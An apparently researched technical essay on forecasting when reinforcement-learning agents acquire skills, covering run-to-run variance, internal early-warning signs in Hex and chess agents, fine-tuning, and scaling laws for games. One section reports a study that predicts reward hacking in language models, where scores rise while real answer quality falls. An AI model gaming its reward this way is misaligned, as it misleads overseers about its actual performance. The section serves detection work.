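The forecast gives the agent in a new run a 64 percent chance of learning the skill within the budget and a 50 percent chance of learning it within 120 million games. A forecaster who used only the six successful runs would have predicted an average onset of 97 million games and no risk of failure.

The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to the skill, such as a computer crash. If a developer stops runs because they look hopeless, the remaining runs are better than average and the forecast is too optimistic.

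The data can't show whether the last three runs were slow or stuck, and the only direct test is to extend a few of them well past the budget. If one learns the skill at 260 million games, a bigger budget would help. If none does by 600 million, the forecaster should probably treat failure as a separate outcome with its own probability.

Runs that skip a stage need different treatment from runs that may still reach it. A mouse that goes straight from phase 1 to phase 3 has no reason to return to phase 2b, however long it trains. If 10 of 15 runs enter phase 2b and the other 5 skip it, the estimated chance of entering it is 67 percent. Treating the 5 as censored would overstate that chance, because censoring implies that they could still enter the phase later.

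### When only one large run is affordable

A developer often has the budget for only one run at full size. The usual substitute is to repeat smaller runs, but their results may vary more or less than those of full-size runs would. The larger Pythia models learned the repetition task more reliably than the smaller ones, whereas the larger networks in the grammar experiment differed more from one another than the smaller ones did.

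Zhao and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions suggests another way to use the budget. The training mixture that split the half-billion-parameter models into two clusters did not split the models with 1.5 billion parameters. These all scored at about the level of guessing or better, so they had at least learned the answer format. Someone who can't repeat a run can therefore try to stay far from the boundary, for instance by using a larger network or more training on the skill, so that the outcome depends less on luck.

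Branching can partly show how much chance affects the onset at the full size. The developer saves a checkpoint before the skill appears, makes several copies and trains each one on different random games. Ten branches that each cover a tenth of the training use about as much compute as one full run. Zhao and colleagues similarly reset parts of finished language models to avoid training each one from scratch. Branches share the same training before the split, so they will probably vary less than independent runs. Zhao and colleagues cite research on language models in which the initial parameters and the order of the data contributed equally to the variation, and branching can show only the effect of the data.

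The developer should also update the forecast during the large run. In the example with ten runs, the chance of success within the budget is 64 percent at the start. An estimated 60 percent of runs still lack the skill after 100 million games, and 36 percent still lack it at the end. If the large run hasn't gained the skill by 100 million games, its chance of success therefore drops to 1 − 0.36/0.60, or 40 percent. At 150 million games, the same calculation gives zero, but only three earlier runs got that far without the skill. Even if the true chance were as high as 63 percent, all three could plausibly have failed, so the estimate of zero is not a reason to stop the run.

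## Looking for early signs inside the agent

Two agents may both score zero on a skill even though one is about to learn it and the other has made no progress. A forecaster who lowers the odds only because the skill has not appeared yet ignores this possible difference. If something measurable inside the agent changes before its behaviour does, the forecaster can tell the two apart.

A proposed early sign must meet three conditions. It must appear long enough before the jump begins to be useful, because a sign that rises together with the success rate gives no advance warning. The forecaster must choose it before knowing the result, as with any measure of a skill. It must also not give too many false alarms.

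False alarms add up because the forecaster looks at every checkpoint. Suppose an agent learns a skill after 100 million games and saves a checkpoint every million. The sign appears at 90 percent of the last five checkpoints before the onset, but also at 5 percent of the 95 before those. On average, that gives 4.5 correct warnings and 4.75 false ones. Waiting for two warnings in a row would cut false alarms to about 0.2 per run and still catch 99 percent of onsets if errors at neighbouring checkpoints were independent. They probably aren't, since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. Runs in which the agent never learns the skill add more false alarms, because every warning in them is false.

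### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations and produce better move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to match those probabilities.

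*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied when an agent of this kind learned nine concepts in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their two edges of the board wins. The simplest concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the pieces. Six other concepts also concern connections, and the last two are kinds of empty cell not worth filling.

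A behavioural test checks whether the agent can use a concept. For each connection concept, the researchers built 100 boards on which the agent wins if it plays the expected moves and loses otherwise. The expected moves had to be the only way to win because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one, so in a won position it often ignores the obvious move.

A linear probe tests whether a network contains information about a concept. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the concept and some without, and recorded the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes. They fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activations to predict whether the concept was present. If the predictions are accurate on new boards, the information is easy to read from that layer. It may also have been easy to read from the board itself, so they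 trained a second probe on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

The researchers applied both methods to 21 checkpoints (their appendix lists 20), about one for every 5 percent of training. The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through. For most concepts, the probes improved later than the tests, so they do not work as an early sign. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds a concept first, and the network picks it up as the network is trained to match the search.

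The two ladder concepts were an exception, since the probes detected them easily. But the control probes also did well on them, perhaps because these patterns occur along the edges and have few possible layouts. A forecaster who relied on raw probe accuracy could have mistaken the high scores for an early sign of the skill.

The search passed the tests before the network did by itself. A forecaster predicting when the network alone will be able to complete a bridge can therefore use the search's success as an early warning. But the complete agent plays with the search switched on, so it already has the skill by the time the search passes.

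The most promising sign was the score of the correct move. Lovering and colleagues counted how often this score was more than one standard deviation above the average. This share began to rise before the agent passed the tests. For the bridge, the agent could use the concept about 60 percent of the way through training. The network learned which cells are neighbours only after its first improvements on the tests. The researchers had wondered whether it was learning this earlier, and what it learned in that early period remains unclear.

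Anyone who knows the correct move could choose this measure in advance. But Lovering and colleagues say only that it rises earlier, and they had too few checkpoints to date the rise precisely. The agent also eventually learned all seven connection concepts, so those concepts can't reveal false alarms. A fair check needs a skill that the agent never fully masters. One candidate is avoiding useless cells, which the final agent still filled in about a quarter of the tests.

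An agent may also pass a test by a simpler route than the tester intended. All the connection tests involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, so getting better at blocking in general could raise every score. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in small transformers that learned to complete equations whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. With 200 equations in a sequence, the model could copy about 90 percent of the answers from earlier ones. The researchers therefore also tested it on equations whose answers it couldn't copy, and its accuracy on those stayed low at first and then jumped.

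### The short window in chess

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a larger network as it learned chess over a million gradient steps. Many of the concepts they probed for came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions by hand-written rules, and the researchers wrote 116 more. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each checkpoint needs its own probes because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a probe fitted at one checkpoint gets worse on others as the network's internal representations change.

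They also tried to reproduce the network's estimate of who was winning as a weighted combination of a few concepts. The weights show which concepts best account for the estimate at each stage.

| Gradient steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network's estimate came to reflect material, the value of the pieces on the board |
| From about 32,000 | Many probes improved, and the estimate began to reflect king safety, threats and mobility |
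| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopted standard openings |
| By 128,000 | The probe for Stockfish's total score levelled off, and the piece values approached those in chess books |

The openings changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all first moves roughly equal probability. Over about the next 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of training, it adopted one of the most popular first moves, advancing the king's pawn two squares. The combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies rose from 20 to 80 percent between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

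Most of the probes improved while the openings were already changing, so they give no useful warning of that change. McGrath and colleagues also report the probe results at training steps that double each time (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000), so it would be hard to see if a probe improved shortly before the openings changed.

Material is a better candidate for an early sign, because it began to matter about 15,000 steps before the openings changed. Beginners also learn the value of the pieces first, so a chess teacher could have predicted this order, but not the length of the gap. The gap would also change with the setup. McGrath and colleagues point out that the onset would shift if the copy of the network that plays the games were updated more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

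In the chess experiment, a rising move probability, the sign that looked most promising in Hex, was not always followed by a lasting strategy. After both sides had moved their king's pawns, two moves for White quickly gained probability: bringing out the king's knight and advancing the queen's pawn. The network kept the knight move as its standard choice but dropped the pawn move almost as quickly as it had picked it up.

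Concepts developed very similarly across repeated runs, but the final strategy could differ. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous chess opening, the agents from two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, while the agents from the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. So even if a sign correctly shows when the change happens, it may not show which strategy will result.

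Probing only one layer can also be misleading. In the well-trained network, information about threats was easiest to read from an early layer and much harder from later ones. A forecaster who probed only the last layer could have concluded that the network had hardly learned about threats.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between checkpoints before he saw any of the measurements. He found that the agent evaluated material poorly at 16,000 steps but well at 32,000, and that its main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. His findings support the timing in the table and suggest that an expert who studied the games would have noticed the changes about as early as the probes detected them.

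### A strong player that cannot read ladders

Overall playing strength can be a poor sign of a particular skill. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, and the other keeps extending them diagonally across the board to escape. Each move is easy to predict, and beginners soon learn the technique. But a player may have to look 30 or more moves ahead to know whether the chase will succeed.

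AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 predecessor of AlphaZero, improved smoothly at Go. It overtook the original AlphaGo in only 36 hours, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Yet DeepMind noticed that it learned ladders late in training, as Facebook AI (2019) recounts. Facebook's researchers then built an open version of AlphaZero for Go. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that this version learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them.

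They tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout training. *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum thread that quotes the results, shows that ladder play improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after each reduction and then recovered. The success rate can therefore cross a threshold, fall back below it and cross it again. A forecaster who didn't know about the changes in learning rate might mistake the recovery for a new skill. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulated continuations per move improved the program's ladder play but didn't eliminate the mistakes.

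### Hidden progress during a plateau

The clearest cases of hidden progress come from networks that learn from correct answers. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones. The answer depends on whether a few particular positions contain an odd number of ones, but the network isn't told which positions matter. Even if it has found all but one of them, it can't do better than a coin toss. Barak and colleagues showed that training gradually strengthened the right solution while accuracy stayed flat, so the network was not relying on a lucky guess, even though its accuracy made it look that way.

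A related phenomenon is delayed generalisation, or grokking. A network trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 7 is 4) soon gets all of those right but remains near chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums suddenly rises.

Barez and colleagues describe how Nanda and others (2023) explained this by analysing the inside of a finished network. They found that it used trigonometry, in effect turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. From this they derived progress measures, quantities that show how far the algorithm has developed inside the network. At earlier checkpoints, these measures showed that the algorithm had developed gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped when the algorithm was complete and the network removed the memorised answers.

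These measures start to change long before the jump. They fail the second test because the researchers needed the finished network to find out what to measure. Someone retraining the network on the same kind of sums could use them to forecast the jump, but they wouldn't help predict a new skill whose mechanism nobody knows.

Grokking also occurs under unusual conditions, typically when a network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples, while agents in self-play keep producing new games. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have not shown that the numerical results carry over even to ordinary language models.

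Language models provide some examples of early internal changes. Barez and colleagues cite one in which the model began to track grammatical relations between words before it improved on a grammar test. When the researchers suppressed this tracking, they delayed the improvement. The tracking is therefore a more convincing sign than one that merely rose first, because it helped produce the skill.

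### Does a rising LLC give warning?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is appealing as an early sign because researchers can measure it without specifying a skill in advance. In the mouse experiments, Elliott and colleagues found that the LLC rose with each jump in skill, but they do not claim that it rose before the jump.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the LLC would change before skill does. It measures the complexity of the current solution, which needn't rise before the network starts to leave that solution. The estimate is most meaningful when the network has settled into a solution, so it is hardest to interpret during a change. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at only six checkpoints per phase in their comparison of 25 runs, so they could have missed a short lead.

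The LLC can also change when the policy doesn't. In the second half of phase 3, it fell gradually while the mouse kept walking straight to the cheese. A warning rule that reacted to any change would have given a false alarm, although one that reacted only to rises would not. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated using the LLC to forecast a jump.

A variant of the LLC may be more useful. Wang and others (2025) estimated it separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer. The curves for different heads gradually diverged, revealing which heads were taking on different roles. Elliott and colleagues suggest doing the same for the layers of an agent, which might reveal changes that don't yet show in the policy. However, the method takes a lot of compute and has so far worked only in toy models.

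### A warning system for reward hacking

Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 result by Abahana and others that is closer to a working warning system. It concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts what people will approve of. Sometimes the scores rise while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call reward hacking. Abahana and others predicted reward hacking from the reward model's uncertainty, the change in the policy and the variety of the answers.

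The predictor has an ROC-AUC of 0.82, so if one case leads to reward hacking and another doesn't, it gives the first a higher risk 82 percent of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but it can still produce many false alarms. A typical predictor with this score could catch about 74 percent of real cases while also giving false warnings in 26 percent of the others. If one case in 20 led to reward hacking, about 87 percent of the warnings would be false. Such warnings may justify a closer look at the agent, but not stopping a run.

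### Using fine-tuning to bring a skill forward

A forecaster can try to bring out a skill by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task, instead of looking for it inside the network. Barez and colleagues summarise work by Snell and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker language models than it otherwise would. Snell's team measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a formula to the results. Using only small models, they could then predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

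This method does well on two of the three tests. The forecaster can state in advance how much lead it gives, at least in terms of compute, and needs to choose the task but not to understand the network's internals. The main worry is false alarms, because with enough extra training, even a network that was nowhere near learning a skill may learn it from scratch.

The forecaster can reduce this problem by giving the same fine-tuning to an untrained network and to several earlier checkpoints for comparison. If the latest checkpoint needs a tenth as many practice games as the untrained network to learn the skill, ordinary training has probably brought the agent closer to it. If both need the same number, success after fine-tuning is not evidence of progress.

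Snell and others compared language models of different strengths, so their results may not hold for checkpoints of a single game-playing agent. In the hide-and-seek transfer tests, agents that had never used tools learned the construction tasks about as well as later agents, which is also a reason for caution.

### Three detectors to run alongside training

Extra attempts, search and fine-tuning are all ways to look for a skill that the agent can't yet show reliably. A forecaster could choose the skill and the test positions before training, then use these methods as follows.

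1. **Give the agent many attempts at each position.** Keep its usual randomness switched on, so that the attempts differ. Suppose an agent starts with a success rate of 0.1 percent and learns according to the two-action formula. When its rate reaches 0.69 percent, it has an even chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At that point, 15 percent of the wait for a 50 percent success rate remains. A forecaster who watched single attempts and waited for a rate of 10 percent would have only 1.3 percent of the wait left. Extra attempts can't help if the agent never succeeds at all.

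2. **Add search where the game allows it.** The forecaster needs a simulator that can return to an earlier position and try another move. Test each checkpoint with several amounts of search and record the smallest amount that solves half of the positions. Suppose this is 100,000 simulated continuations per move after 20 million games and 10,000 after 40 million, while the agent normally uses 100. If the requirement keeps falling at the same rate, the agent will reach the threshold in normal play after 80 million games. The sign is weaker for agents such as those in hide-and-seek, which don't learn from a search, because nothing in their training passes the search's discoveries on to the network. Search can also be so powerful that it finds skills the network is nowhere near learning. In AlphaGo Zero it was worth around 2,000 Elo points, according to *Learning to Play*. By the Elo formula,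 the network alone would score about one point in 100,000 games against the full program.

3. **Fine-tune copies of some checkpoints.** Record how many practice games each copy needs to pass the threshold, include the untrained control, and then discard the copies so that the main run stays unaffected. If the number needed keeps falling, the skill is getting closer. Practise the skill itself as well as its parts, because an agent may learn each part quickly and still fail to combine them.

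4. **Turn the readings into a warning rule on one set of runs and test it on another.** The first set should include runs that never learn the skill. Suppose the rule gives a warning in all 12 runs that learn it, between 10 and 30 million games before the onset, and in 2 of the 8 that don't. Fix the rule at that point and write down a forecast whenever it gives a warning in the new runs. If these forecasts are no better than those based only on the number of games played, the detector isn't worth its cost.

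## Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones

Probes, search and fine-tuning require an agent that is already in training. To decide whether to pay for a run a hundred times larger than any previous one, a developer needs a forecast before training starts, and has only smaller runs to base it on. Developers usually use a scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs that relates performance to compute, network size or amount of experience.

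Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the error by the same factor:

$$L=A\,C^{-b}$$

L is the error, C is the compute, and A and b are fitted constants. If ten times the compute halves the error, b is 0.30, and a hundred times the compute cuts the error to a quarter. The law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so extrapolating means extending the line. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, so the equivalent law for games is a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute.

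### Hex on seven sizes of board

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and had them play one another to get Elo ratings. A rating of zero was set at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards this small. The project used about 600 hours of graphics card time.

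For each board size and amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. The resulting curve, the compute frontier, is flat while nobody plays better than random, then rises in a straight line, then flattens at perfect play. The rising part follows

$$\text{Elo}=510\log_{10}C-430\,s-4400$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and s is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. Adding one row and one column takes away 430, and it takes about seven times the compute to win those points back, since 10 to the power 430/510 is 7.

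For an agent trained with 10¹⁵ operations on the 9-by-9 board, the formula gives a rating of 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of 2.7 percent against perfect play. With 10¹⁶ operations, the rating rises to −110 and the expected score to 35 percent. The rating reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The table applies the fit to four boards. Nobody in the experiment trained on the last one.

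| Board | Elo of random play | Operations before play improves | Operations for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | −780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7 × 7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9 × 9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 11 × 11 | −2,400 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

(Jones's text states that the compute needed for any improvement grows fourfold with each board size and that the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 Elo. The fitted parameters, which the table uses, imply about twofold and 270.)

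The last row of the table is an extrapolation. Jones tested this method by fitting the formula to only the smaller boards and predicting the frontiers of the larger ones. The predictions were good, and their error shrank exponentially as more small boards were included in the fit. But the extrapolated figure also depends on how the ratings are computed. Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which isn't always true. As a check, Jones rated every agent by its games against a single top agent. The resulting frontier was noisier but had the same shape, and each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed by about ten instead of seven. This frontier implies that perfect play on the 11-by-11 board takes 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than five times the figure in the table.

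Jones notes that the slope resembles that of a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two-thirds of the time. This corresponds to exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, a slope that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses as a reference for language-model agents. The Hex agents' slope was somewhat steeper, at 510 points, which means a player with twice the compute wins 71 percent of games.

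Playing strength also scales predictably in games other than Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that it follows a power law in both network size and compute for Connect Four and Pentago, with similar exponents for the two games.

### Why the Hex line doesn't date a skill

Before the experiment, Jones did not know whether strength would rise in spikes, which might have meant that an agent had suddenly grasped something important. There were no spikes, which is encouraging for predicting an agent's overall strength. The lack of spikes is much weaker evidence that individual skills develop smoothly, because an Elo rating combines all of them. The agent that Lovering and colleagues studied also played Hex, and it began to improve on tests of particular concepts only about halfway through training.

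The frontier also combines results from different networks rather than tracking one agent through training. Each network followed its own S-shaped curve and levelled off, and the frontier passes from one network to another as compute increases. A forecaster can use it to estimate how strong the best agent should be for a given amount of compute, but not to predict what happens at, say, the 40-millionth game of a particular run.

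### When the reward is a poor ruler

Single-player games have no opponents against which to rate an agent, and reward may rise very unevenly as the agent's skill improves. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

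Their solution is to measure an agent by its intrinsic performance, which is the least compute with which any network in the family reaches the same average reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that averaging 10 points takes at least 6 units of compute and averaging 20 takes at least 8. The reward doubles, but intrinsic performance rises only from 6 to 8.

On this scale the best runs lie on a straight line by definition, so the line itself is no discovery. The discovery is that the other runs follow a simple law too. With N parameters and E interactions with the game, intrinsic performance I is approximately

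$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}}=\frac{u}{N^{x}}+\frac{v}{E^{y}}$$

where the remaining symbols are fitted constants. If the network is small, the first term dominates and more practice hardly helps. If practice is short, the second dominates and a larger network hardly helps. The law held for three video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and an artificial task of labelling handwritten digits.

A forecaster can use the law to predict how many interactions a larger network will need to reach a level of performance that a smaller network has already reached. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match the performance of their largest network after about half as many interactions. If a skill reliably appears at a certain average reward, the forecaster can use the same method to predict when the larger network will acquire it.

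The law can't predict performance beyond the best run so far. If no agent has averaged more than 20 points, nobody knows what intrinsic performance corresponds to 25. The fit also leaves out the beginning of training. For the video games and Dota 2, dropping the first sixty-fourth was enough, but in StarPilot that is still about 3 million interactions, and early skills may well appear during them.

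CoinRun, another of the three video games, provides the closest thing to a scaling law for a single named skill, since the agent either collects the coin or doesn't. Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in the easy version. Ten times the compute on the frontier therefore divides the ratio by 2.5, which raises a success rate of 67 percent to 83 percent. But they discarded early data where the ratio was above 0.5, which means success rates below 67 percent. Extended backwards from that point, the formula gives 44 percent with a tenth of the compute and 24 percent with a hundredth, with no plateau. Someone forecasting the onset of a skill would want to know whether the real curve has a plateau there, but the fit doesn't cover that range.

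### Ten months of Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, shows what can go wrong when the runs being compared are not alike. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plot its skill against compute using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The curve climbs steeply at first and then more slowly, up to 770 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.)

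The curve bends at around 600. Berner and colleagues attribute at least part of the bend to two changes they made at about that point. They gave the agent a new action, buying a dead hero back into the game, and moved to a new version of Dota 2. The plot shows each checkpoint's rating in the final version of the game, which puts the earlier ones at a disadvantage. Someone looking for jumps might wrongly attribute all of the bend to a discovery by the agent.

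The team changed the game, the network or the training process more than twenty times in ten months and carried the trained parameters over each time. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth as much as the first agent, and won over 98 percent of its games against the agent that had beaten the champions. A forecast of Rerun's compute based on the first agent's training curve would have been more than five times too high.

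Scaling up a run can change the training setup. Large runs spread the work over many machines, so some of the games used in an update were played by an older version of the agent. In experiments at an eighth of Rerun's scale, data about eight versions old slowed training significantly, and using each piece of data two or three times halved its speed. A law fitted on one machine with fresh data won't account for these slowdowns.

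The skill curve also does not show changes in how the agent played. Early in training, the agent favoured large group fights, and later it learned to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human players do. Berner and colleagues describe this change only in general terms.

### A test at ten and a hundred times the compute

Few studies of agents have tested the predictions of their scaling laws. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did so in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, and fitted laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. They then trained agents with ten and a hundred times as many operations as the largest of those runs.

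The Elo ratings for these one-player games come from a tournament in which every agent plays the same 1,024 levels. An agent beats another on a level if it earns a higher reward. Random play has a rating of zero.

| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

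An error of 80 points changes the expected score between two equal players from 50 to 61 percent, so the prediction was fairly accurate for an extrapolation over a factor of a hundred. Extrapolating average reward in the same way failed. In StarPilot the reward law fitted the small runs but extrapolated badly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs.

Still, both predictions for the largest runs were too high. Among networks of the size the laws recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute added 123 points in Craftax, where the line predicts 224, and 210 in StarPilot, where it predicts 241. With one comparison per game, this may be noise, but it may also be the start of a bend in the line. Hilton and colleagues saw something similar in Dota 2, where ratings departed from the power law at the top, perhaps because they were approaching the best this family of networks could achieve.

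Craftax also contains a change of skill that the law does not predict at all. To leave most levels, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies, but the door from the first level to the dungeon is always open. Fighting is easier than finding that door, so agents learn to fight first. Zheng and colleagues compared networks of two sizes, and both had little success in entering the dungeon with up to 10¹⁴ operations. With 3 × 10¹⁴, the agents entered it and had stopped starting fights.

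The switch temporarily reversed the usual advantage of size. The larger network was better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network gains from playing more games for the same compute. They connect this to the interference between skills that Schaul and colleagues described. The Elo law starts at 10¹⁵ operations, after these changes. It predicts the strength of much larger agents well, but it can't be used to predict when an agent will first enter the dungeon.

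### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Every skill can appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly if performance consists of many separate skills, an agent either has a skill or lacks it, and the agent learns the most frequently needed skills first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this explanation for language models.

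Suppose each game calls for exactly one skill. Number the skills from the most to the least common, and let skill k be the one needed in a share of games

$$f_k=A\,k^{-(1+a)}$$

where a is positive and A makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that the agent learns any skill after meeting m games that call for it. It meets one such game every 1/f_k games, so the onset of skill k comes at

$$n_k=\frac{m}{f_k}=\frac{m}{A}\,k^{1+a}$$

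Turning this around, after n games the agent has learned the first K skills, where

$$K=\left(\frac{A\,n}{m}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

It still fails whenever a game calls for one of the others. The share of such games is the sum of all the remaining frequencies, which for large K is close to an integral:

$$L(n)\approx\int_K^\infty A\,k^{-(1+a)}\,dk=\frac{A}{a}K^{-a}\;\propto\;n^{-a/(1+a)}$$

So the failure rate follows a power law, although each skill arrives all at once. With a = 1 and m = 1,000, it looks like this:

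| Skill | Share of games that need it | Onset (games) | Failure rate just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1,600 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 164,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 16 million | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 1.6 billion | 0.061% |

When the agent learns skill 100, its success rate on the games that need that skill goes from 0 to 100 percent, but its overall success rate rises by only 0.006 percentage points, too little to see on a plot. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a similar finding in real language models, where splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that don't show in the average.

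If the model is right, a forecaster can predict when a skill will appear from how often it is needed and how many encounters it takes to learn (m). The smooth curve alone is not enough, because it gives only the exponent a/(1+a). The forecaster can estimate m from skills the agent already has. If three skills needed in 1, 0.5 and 0.2 percent of games appeared after 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 games, then m is about 1,000 for each, and a skill needed in one game in 10,000 should appear after about 10 million games.

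The smooth curve can't confirm that the frequency model is right. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time, and describes a rival, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. If each skill takes equally long, the Domino model's failure rate falls as n to the power −a. Both models then fit a failure rate that halves whenever the number of games quadruples, the frequency model with a = 1 and the Domino model with a = ½. But skill 100 takes a hundred times as many games as skill 10 in the frequency model and only ten times as many in the Domino model.

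### Board positions in AlphaZero

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) tested the frequency model on agents that learn by self-play. They couldn't list an agent's skills, so they used board positions as a stand-in and measured how well networks of different sizes predicted the winner from each position.

In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position falls as a power of its frequency rank. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and it also describes word frequencies in a language. It comes largely from the rules of the games. Every game passes through the same few opening positions and then branches out, so even random play produces roughly the same curve.

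The agents predicted the most frequent positions best, as the model implies. An earlier version of the work, *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero*, adds that they also learned these positions first. Ranking positions by difficulty would have predicted the wrong order, because the most frequent positions are the openings, and a conventional solver needs far longer to work out an opening than a position near the end of the game.

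Neumann and Gros also varied the amount of randomness in trained agents' moves, which changes how often each position comes up. The scaling exponent changed along with these frequencies. They checked that the quality of the moves stayed the same over the range of randomness they used, so the frequencies probably caused the change in the exponent.

The details fit less well. The model predicts that a network of a given size has learned every position up to some rank and none beyond it, but the error rose smoothly with rank. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions aren't independent skills. The measured frequencies also fit the model poorly. They fall with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0, which corresponds to a value of a at or below zero, and for such values the derivation above gives no falling power law. Positions can therefore support the claim about the order of learning, but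 the formula can't predict an onset from their exponent.

In two other games, Oware and Checkers, strength rose with network size and then fell. Players of these games remove pieces from the board, so play converges on a limited number of endings, which come up very often. In Oware, the share of positions that are endgames jumps to more than 80 percent beyond about the hundred most common positions. The largest networks predicted these endings better than small networks but predicted openings worse. During training, the largest network's error on openings fell and then rose. Openings matter more because a short search can solve most endings.

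Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger, so the decline doesn't mean that these agents had reached perfect play. Extrapolating from the smaller Oware networks would not have predicted the decline. Counting common positions, which takes almost no compute, would at least have shown that Oware differs from Connect Four.

### The frequencies don't stay put

The frequency model comes from language models, which learn from a fixed collection of text. An agent in self-play creates its own experience, and the frequencies change as it learns. The onset then comes when the encounters add up to m:

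$$\int_0^{n_k} f_k(n)\,dn=m$$

Suppose seekers need 100,000 games against forts to learn to use ramps, and hiders build forts in 1 percent of games. The model predicts an onset at 10 million games. But if the hiders master forts after 5 million games and then build them half the time, the seekers get their remaining 50,000 encounters in another 100,000 games, and the onset comes at 5.1 million. If the hiders instead give up forts for some other way of hiding, the seekers never learn to use ramps.

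Such shifts can be fast. In the chess experiments of McGrath and colleagues, four replies to the king's pawn became standard within a few percent of training, which made the positions that follow from them far more common. Predicting how often such positions will occur therefore requires predicting the jumps that change their frequency, which is the original problem.

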